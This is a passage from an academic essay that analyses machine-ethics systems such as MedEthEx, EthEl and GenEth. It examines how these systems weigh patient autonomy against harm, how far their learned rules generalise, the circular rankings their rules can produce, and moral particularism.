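MedEthEx risks giving autonomy too much weight instead. A care home resident with a contagious infection might refuse an antibiotic on religious grounds. Anderson and colleagues justify accepting a fully autonomous refusal by saying that the decision concerns the patient's own body, but this decision also concerns the other residents' bodies. MedEthEx would still accept the refusal, because its harm scale covers only harm to the patient and its clause for fully autonomous refusals ignores harm altogether. Respect for autonomy is therefore absolute in this dilemma, although Susan Anderson insisted in the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues that no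 duty should be. The Andersons could fairly answer that they never trained the program on contagious patients.

### Autonomy as a part of welfare

Lucas and Comstock think autonomy gets too much protection. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, they imagine a successor to EthEl called HedonMed, which looks for any action that does well enough for everyone's happiness, a standard they call satisficing. HedonMed counts autonomy as one good among several because feeling in control of one's life is critical to living well. On rare occasions, it would override a patient's decision for the sake of welfare. In their words, "The duty to respect autonomy is satisfied whenever welfare is satisficed."

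Lucas and Comstock argue that no informed, reasonable person would accept a loss of autonomy that was not in her best interests overall. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that she would accept every loss that *is* in her best interests. The Andersons trained MedEthEx on the case of a patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of his religion. He may be informed and reasonable, yet he does not accept such a loss. Lucas and Comstock say in a note that they will not address how far a machine must defer to religious views, which is an awkward omission given this case.

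Their standard of "well enough" is also hard to reconcile with overriding anyone. They define it as making some people happier without making anyone unhappy, but a patient whose robot overrules her will often be unhappy. In their example, a doctor leaves Paul in mild pain because Peter needs the same medication to survive. This also fails to meet the standard if Paul's pain counts as unhappiness.

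Lucas and Comstock describe EthEl as adding up its scores. An hour after a missed dose that can safely wait, reminding the patient scores (0, 0, −1) and waiting scores (0, 0, +2), so they compare −1 with 2 and conclude that EthEl should wait. MedEthEx's clauses give the same answer without any addition. The two methods also give the same answer for the medicine of small benefit, where Hooker and Kim's scores add up to −1 for notifying and 1 for silence. They give different answers for the religious patient. The scores add up to 3 for trying again and −2 for accepting his refusal, so a machine that added them would keep pressing him.

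Some people object that no machine should put numbers on values. Lucas and Comstock illustrate the objection with John, who arrives fifteen minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15 to make up for it. George would be offended whatever the amount, because John seems not to understand friendship. Lucas and Comstock reply that every attempt to program ethics, including the Andersons', has this problem, and that it may be less serious than it looks. Patients dislike rating their pain from 1 to 10, but with some prompting they usually find a number that satisfies them.

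This does not solve HedonMed's problem, because a pain score only ranks one person's sensations. HedonMed has to weigh pain against the feeling of being in control, and Paul's happiness against Peter's, which requires a common unit. MedEthEx doesn't need one, because its numbers are labels for categories such as "some harm" and "severe harm", and each clause compares a duty only with its own minimum. You could replace the numbers with words and get the same 18 verdicts.

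The later robot relies more heavily on arithmetic. In the 2017 table, moving from a reminder to a warning lowers the autonomy score by one point, and moving from a warning to notifying the overseer lowers it by another. A rule stated in differentials has to treat these steps as equal, even though a patient might not mind the warning and be furious about the email to the overseer.

### Who judges that a refusal is not fully autonomous?

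Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, or pressing her to change it, for her own good. MedEthEx allows a health worker to press a patient only when her refusal is less than fully autonomous, so this safeguard depends on how her autonomy is judged. The program distinguishes nine combinations of possible harm and benefit, and in seven of them that judgment alone determines the verdict. In the other two, there is no possible harm and at most a modest benefit, and the health worker should accept the refusal either way.

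The health worker who recommended the treatment also judges whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. Anderson and colleagues say that internal constraints, such as irrational fears or values that are likely to change over time, can make a decision less than fully autonomous. Suppose a woman refuses a blood thinner because her sister bled to death while taking one. If her doctor respects this reason, accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy and the principle favours accepting it. If he thinks the fear is irrational, the score drops to +1 and he should try again to change her mind. A doctor who is sure the drug is important will find it easier to call her fear irrational, so his medical opinion can affect the autonomy score as well as the harm score. Something similar may be happening in the training case about facial surgery, where the patient says he has resigned himself to being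 an outcast and the doctor is convinced that he is depressed.

The worst MedEthEx can recommend is another conversation, which may well help a frightened patient. But its clauses don't limit the number of conversations. If she refuses again for the same reasons, the scores will be the same, and MedEthEx will recommend yet another conversation.

EthEl has a weaker safeguard, at least as Scientific American describes it. The robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously damage her welfare. This rule drops the condition that the decision not be fully autonomous, although the article assumes that the patient is a competent adult. MedEthEx's clauses produce exactly this rule if every refusal gets the lower autonomy score of +1. With the score of +2 that Lucas and Comstock give for waiting, the autonomy differential between waiting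 and reminding would always be 3, and the robot would never remind anyone. So if EthEl uses MedEthEx's clauses, it can remind patients only if it treats all of them as less than fully autonomous.

This is harmless when a patient has forgotten, since she has made no decision for the robot to override. It matters when she refuses, because none of the overseer's five inputs concerns her reasons, so the robot cannot distinguish a considered refusal from a confused one. Lucas and Comstock believe that EthEl will never override a fully autonomous decision. That is true of MedEthEx's rule, but this robot has no means of recognising such a decision. The Andersons could reply that an email overrides nothing and brings in a person who can ask her why. That is surely right for a drug like insulin, where a missed dose can kill. It is less convincing when the patient has already explained her reasons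 to the doctor and the robot reports her anyway.

Hooker and Kim's theory also leaves room for paternalism. They hold that interfering with behaviour that has no coherent rationale does not violate autonomy, though it may be wrong for other reasons. Someone still has to decide whose reasons are coherent. By analogy with the unseen car, the cancer patient who denies his illness has a plan only for the situation in which he has no cancer, so treating him would not interfere with that plan. On this reading, their theory protects him less than MedEthEx does, since forced treatment is never an option in MedEthEx.

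Critics of care robots raise concerns that a single autonomy score can hide. According to Gunkel, Noel and Amanda Sharkey worry about robots infantilising the people in their care and about those people's rights to privacy, personal liberty and social contact. Repeatedly reminding an adult who has already said no could easily infantilise her. The later robot must also watch her for much of the day to detect persistent immobility and lack of interaction, yet none of its seven duties concerns privacy. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed 43 publications on social robots for *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*. Their initial list has separate entries for physical dependency, emotional attachment, manipulation, control over the robot, and the humiliation some people might feel when dealing with one.

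The 2017 table also gives no action a score above 0 for autonomy, so it treats autonomy only as something a robot can damage. That fits a healthy person who wants to be left alone. An article in Health Care Ethics USA describes frail older patients who can make decisions but lack the strength to carry them out, an ability Bart Collopy calls "executional capacity". For them, a robot that fetches a coat or takes a message may do more for autonomy than one that keeps its distance. The Andersons' robot gets a positive score for seeking such tasks, but only under the duty to do good.

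In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, Misselhorn (2019) objects that the Andersons rely on ethicists, that their three principles are too coarse to separate physical health from mental well-being, and that their rules do not account for what an individual patient values. She proposes a robot that would instead ask the person it cares for. During a training phase, it would present scenarios to learn how its owner ranks values such as health, privacy and autonomy, and it would keep adjusting as the owner comments on its decisions. Someone who is afraid of falling might want the robot to intervene whenever they have not moved for a while, while someone else might find that unbearable.

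Misselhorn recognises that some older people have learned to expect too little, even believing that they don't deserve treatment, and she would discuss such views with them in interviews or focus groups. Her paper is a plan for this research and reports no results. Ramanayake and Nallur consulted a care practitioner and two ethicists, and Abbo and colleagues put their list of values to experts in the ethics of technology, so neither team provides the views of older people that she wants. Misselhorn limits her design to people who live at home and have no cognitive impairment. For a resident whose memory is failing, somebody else would still have to judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous.

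## Does a rule learned from a few cases hold for new ones?

MedEthEx learned its principle from four of its 18 possible cases. In their 2006 article, Anderson and colleagues point out that the principle covers all of the other 14, and they take this as support for their approach. The strength of that support depends on how many of those 14 verdicts the four training cases had already determined.

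### What the four cases settle

If one action is preferable to another, it should remain preferable in a second case that differs only in that the action does as well or better on every duty, relative to the alternative. Anderson and colleagues call this a commonsense inference, and decision theorists call it dominance. In training case 1, the health worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal of a life-saving antibiotic, and the differentials for accepting are −4, −4, +3. If the antibiotic would prevent only some harm, the first differential, for nonmaleficence, rises to −2 and the other two stay the same, so accepting must still be right.

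The table applies this inference to the published scores.

| Type of refusal | Cases outside training | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 8 | Accept | Dominance, from case 1 |
| Not fully autonomous, no harm or benefit at stake | 1 | Accept | Dominance, from case 2 |
| Not fully autonomous, both harm and benefit at stake | 3 | Try again | Dominance, from case 3 |
| Not fully autonomous, harm but no benefit at stake | 2 | Try again | Extrapolation |

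So 12 of the 14 verdicts follow from the training cases by dominance, and only two are real extrapolations. An example might be a patient who refuses a vaccine because of a false rumour, when the vaccine would prevent an illness but not otherwise improve her life. The differentials for trying again are +2, 0, −2 if the illness would do some harm and +4, 0, −2 if the harm would be severe. The second of these verdicts also follows from the first by dominance.

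Anderson and colleagues rely on that one extrapolation when they say their principle supports Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence matter more than violations of beneficence. Under the principle, a modest benefit does not justify challenging a refusal that is less than fully autonomous, but a modest harm does. The verdict on the modest benefit comes from training case 2, but no ethicist supplied the verdict on the modest harm.

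A rule that counts harm and benefit equally would also give the right verdict in all four training cases. It would accept every fully autonomous refusal, and otherwise try again whenever the levels of harm and benefit (0, 1 or 2 each) add up to at least 2. But it would accept the refusal of the vaccine against the milder illness. MedEthEx's program reached the other verdict because no negative example forced it to require any benefit in clause 3. Asking a few bioethicists about the vaccine would be a better test of Ross's view.

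### Ties and circles

Anderson and colleagues also planned to try the principle on other dilemmas involving the same three duties. Outside the original 18 cases, its clauses can make each of two actions preferable to the other. For example, suppose action A scores (0, 2, −1) for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and action B scores (1, −1, 1). A's differentials against B are −1, +3, −2, which satisfy clause 4. B's differentials against A are +1, −3, +2, which satisfy clauses 2 and 3.

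One can read this result as a tie. Clause 2 also holds when two actions have identical scores, so "preferable" in practice means something like "at least as good". GenEth's learning procedure starts from a principle under which every action is preferable to every other, which Anderson and Anderson describe as all actions being equally preferable.

But there are many such ties. Leaving aside identical scores, two actions can differ in 364 ways on MedEthEx's scale, counting a difference and its reverse as one. The four training verdicts settle 241 of these by dominance. Of the remaining 123, the clauses rank one action above the other in 48 and produce a tie in 75. Many of these differences could never arise between accepting a refusal and trying again, so the ties are not a fault in MedEthEx as an adviser. They do suggest that, for other kinds of choices, the rule adds little to what the training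 cases already settle.

The clauses can also rank three actions in a circle, such as A (2, 0, −2), B (0, 0, 0) and C (−2, 0, 2). On MedEthEx's definitions, A could be forcing treatment on a patient to prevent severe harm, and C could be respecting a fully autonomous refusal even though severe harm will follow. B is neutral on every duty.

| Comparison | Differentials | Clause satisfied |
|---|---|---|
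| A over B | +2, 0, −2 | 3 |
| B over C | +2, 0, −2 | 3 |
| C over A | −4, 0, +4 | 1 |

No clause holds in the opposite direction for any of these pairs, so none is a tie. The circle arises because clause 3 allows a loss of two points of autonomy in exchange for preventing harm. Two such losses add up to four points, and under clause 1, any autonomy advantage of three or more is decisive.

The first two steps have the same differentials as the vaccine case, so they rely on the rule's extrapolation. But a similar circle follows from the ethicists' own verdicts. If A becomes (2, 2, −2) and C becomes (−2, −2, 2), the first two steps have exactly the differentials of the cancer patient in training case 3. The last step has the differentials −4, −4, +4, which are at least as good on every duty as those of the religious patient in case 1. Any rule that uses only differentials, matches both verdicts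 and respects dominance must therefore contain this circle. More training cases of the same kind cannot remove it, but a separate feature for whether the refusal is fully autonomous might, because the two patients' cases would then differ in kind as well as in degree.

None of this affects MedEthEx's advice. MedEthEx compares only two actions, which is too few to form a circle, and in each of its 18 cases exactly one of the two is preferable.

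A circular ranking would be a problem for a robot that sorts a whole list of actions. In a scenario from their 2015 paper, Anderson and Anderson imagine EthEl re-sorting its actions throughout the day. It leaves its charger to visit residents, and lets one of them postpone his medication because he is in the middle of a conversation. When he ignores a second reminder, EthEl fetches a nurse because he will soon be in much pain without the drug. Each step depends on finding the best of several actions. If the rule ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, a program that compares them one after another can end up with any of the three, depending on the order of the list. If it starts with A and B, it keeps A and then replaces it with C. If it starts with B and C, it keeps B and then replaces it with A.

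The GenEth paper appears to rule this out. Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can define "a transitive binary relation over a set of actions", which sorts the actions into groups of equal preference. In a transitive relation, if A is preferable to B and B to C, then A is preferable to C. MedEthEx's clauses are not transitive over the full range of scores, and nothing in GenEth's learning procedure guarantees transitivity. Treating all the actions in a circle as equal would make the relation transitive, but forcing treatment on a patient and respecting his refusal would then count as equally good, and the robot would be free to do either.

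The Andersons' eldercare robot may not have this problem, since its principle covers more duties and comes from different cases. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the principle divides the possible comparisons into 13 regions. Testing it for circles would require its clauses, which the 2017 slides by Anderson and colleagues do not include. A robot could also check for circles each time it acts, since six actions make only 15 pairs.

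### How GenEth repairs a rule

GenEth's published example is a car that must decide whether to take over from its driver. The table gives the differentials in this order: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people.

| Case | Verdict | Differentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | Leave | 0, 0, +2, 0, 0 |
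| 2. Driver drifts in and out of lane with nothing ahead | Take over | 0, +2, −2, 0, 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave | 0, 0, +2, −2, +2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take over | +1, 0, −2, 0, +4 |
| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take over | 0, 0, −2, +4, 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take over | 0, 0, −2, 0, +2 |

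Case 1 involves only the first three features. If the ethicist described case 5 using only those three, the two cases would look identical, because in both the actions differ only in the driver's autonomy. But the verdicts are opposite, so GenEth would flag a contradiction. Anderson and Anderson reason that if both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way that the description leaves out, either in kind or in degree. Here the difference is in kind, so the ethicist adds speed as a feature.

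A difference in degree requires a wider scale. If speed could score only −1 or +1, mild and extreme speeding would get the same score. An ethicist who wanted the car to intervene only in the extreme case would produce another contradiction, and widening the scale to −2 through +2 would remove it. In the Andersons' own run, the ethicist made such changes without waiting for a contradiction, adding two features with case 3 and widening two scales with case 4.

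From all six cases, GenEth learned that one action is preferable to the other if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. It is at least 1 point better on staying in lane.
2. It is at least 1 point better on preventing collisions.
3. It is at least 1 point better on preventing imminent harm.
4. It is at least 1 point better on speed and at most 1 point worse on preventing harm.
5. It is at most 1 point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

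Condition 4 shows how far GenEth generalises. It comes from case 5, where the driver greatly exceeds the limit. The speed differential in that case is 4, but the condition requires only 1. If mild speeding scores −1 and obeying the limit +1, the differential is 2, so the car should take over from a mildly speeding driver too.

Condition 1 is more dangerous. Case 6 could be changed so that the next lane is empty and the car can save the pedestrian only by taking over and swerving into it. Condition 3 then makes taking over preferable because it is better at preventing harm, but condition 1 makes leaving the driver in control preferable because it is better for staying in lane. The rule therefore treats hitting the pedestrian and leaving the lane as a tie.

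The Andersons acknowledge that the rule comes from relatively few cases, does not cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and would probably improve with more cases. Any verdict on an untested case is provisional. In this example, one more case would be enough to correct the rule. If the ethicist entered the case of the pedestrian and the empty lane with the verdict "take over", GenEth would have to restrict condition 1 so that it no longer applied when staying in lane caused much more harm.

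They also stress that people can trace each condition to the cases behind it, which is a real advantage. Condition 1 comes from case 2, where the driver drifts with nothing ahead of him. An engineer who looked up that case could see at once that the condition omits "with nothing ahead".

But somebody has to examine the rule, or think of the new case, before a car meets that case on the road. GenEth helps by suggesting types of case that might refine a principle. It could also search its own rule for ties between actions with very different scores and ask the ethicist about them. The Ethical Turing Test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because only two of its eight driving questions were new. One was about mild speeding, and the other repeated the hay bale case without the vehicle behind.

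The problem also weakens one of the Andersons' arguments for ILP. They say their rule would cover more untested examples than a decision tree, which classifies a case by checking its features in sequence. But broader coverage is little help where the rule covers both an action and its opposite.

### Can the machine recognise the features?

Even a good rule needs correct scores. Dennis and Fisher reviewed the main implemented systems for ethical reasoning, including GenEth, and found that most of the work had gone into choosing between actions once the ethical facts were known. The published case studies either used very simple methods to get those facts or supplied them in advance. A robot can measure its battery fairly easily, but detecting a threat to someone's privacy or free will is much harder. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulating the consequences of an action, which works for collisions,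 would help much with either kind of threat.

Anderson and Anderson separate these tasks. They regard time and probability as "meta-features", which affect a feature's score but do not belong in the principle. A different part of the system should work out, for instance, how likely a missed dose is to cause harm by six o'clock. This keeps the principle short, but a mistake in that other part can reverse the verdict even when the principle works correctly.

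Dennis and Fisher also question the choice of features. The eldercare robot has one duty to maintain its readiness, which mostly concerns its battery, and another to do good, which could include almost anything. They say researchers lack an account of what makes a feature suitable, whether some features belong under others, and when a feature should carry information about severity or uncertainty.

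The number of features also affects testing. Three duties scored from −2 to +2 allow 729 combinations of differentials, as Anderson and colleagues calculated for MedEthEx. Seven duties on the same scale would allow 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, and ethicists could be asked about only a tiny fraction of these. Dennis and Fisher warn that programmers may incorrectly implement a rule as complex as the robot's, or that the rule may not express people's values in the first place. They recommend model checking, in which a program examines every state a system can reach and checks whether a stated property always holds. This can find implementation errors, but it can detect a failure to express people's values only if somebody has already stated what the rule should do.

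### Does a duty always pull in the same direction?

The inference by dominance assumes that doing better on a duty always counts in an action's favour. Moral particularists deny this. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, holds that a feature can count for an action in one situation and against it in another. For example, the fact that people would enjoy something is usually a reason to do it, but if they would enjoy watching someone be humiliated, their enjoyment makes the humiliation worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces the idea to Aristotle, who thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part" and that judging a particular case depends on perception.

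If Dancy is right, the 12 verdicts that seemed safe are not guaranteed either. GenEth is especially vulnerable to this objection because once it infers a duty from a feature, that feature always counts for or against an action in the same way. For example, the eldercare robot has a duty to minimise non-interaction. This is sensible for most lonely residents, but a woman whose husband has just died may want to be left alone, in which case the robot's company would make things worse.

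The Andersons could add a feature for wanting to be alone, or have the robot score its company differently on that day. Either would probably work for her. But an ethicist can reconcile almost any two verdicts by adding a feature, so a principle's fit with its existing cases is little evidence that it will fit the next one. And if the robot adjusts the scores to the situation, it makes the difficult moral judgment before it applies the principle.

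Misselhorn relates this to the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying in advance which information will be relevant to a decision. Any new fact about a resident could matter. She does not think this defeats rule-based ethics, and cites the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, who hold that general principles can capture part of morality. Such partial principles are probably enough for a machine with a narrow job. MedEthEx's clauses may be reliable for ordinary refusals of treatment even if no list of clauses could cover all of medicine.

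Marcello Guarini, a philosopher who trained simple neural networks to classify moral cases, criticizes particularism in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*. He disputes Dancy's suggestion that neural networks might show how people can classify situations without relying on principles. He also doubts that Dancy's view can explain why some analogies between cases are closer than others. People need standards to pick out the respects in which two cases are alike, and Guarini is interested in standards short and simple enough for a person to survey. A prima facie duty is a standard of this kind, since it makes a feature count for or against an action without settling the verdict. His argument therefore gives some support to the Andersons' list of duties, though not to the minimums their programs attach to it.

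Another option is to keep the cases themselves instead of reducing them to a rule. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues propose a robot guided by cases drawn from several ethical frameworks, because people do not agree on one correct theory. Anderson and Anderson considered case-based reasoning for GenEth but rejected it because it would not distil what is ethically relevant into a principle. Case-based reasoning also has to decide which stored case is most like the new one, and Guarini's standards apply to that decision.

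### Later systems that learn ethical rules

Other researchers have since used ILP to learn ethical rules for customer service. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019), a trainer enters customers' requests and a chatbot's replies, and marks each reply as ethical or unethical. One reply claims without evidence that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer marks it as unethical. The program's first rule is that *every* answer is unethical. When the trainer adds a reply that has supporting evidence, the program narrows the rule to answers without evidence. From later examples, it learns that spreading a false belief is unethical but that appealing to customers' emotions need not be.

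MedEthEx learns which of two actions is better, whereas this program learns whether a single reply is acceptable, so its rules cannot produce circular rankings. But it has the same difficulty with recognising features. The examples already state whether a reply has supporting evidence or spreads a false belief, which would often be the hardest thing for a real chatbot to determine. Dyoub and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on a small set of examples, gave no accuracy figures, and left testing in real conversations for future work.

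Their 2020 survey, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, still describes ILP as promising for ethics, partly because people can read its rules, but says that no existing approach to machine ethics is fully convincing. It cites a 2018 experiment in which people could not work out a concept from the data themselves but could apply the definition an ILP program had learned. This is good evidence that people can understand such rules, but the experiment did not involve ethics, where people would also have to judge whether the definition was right.
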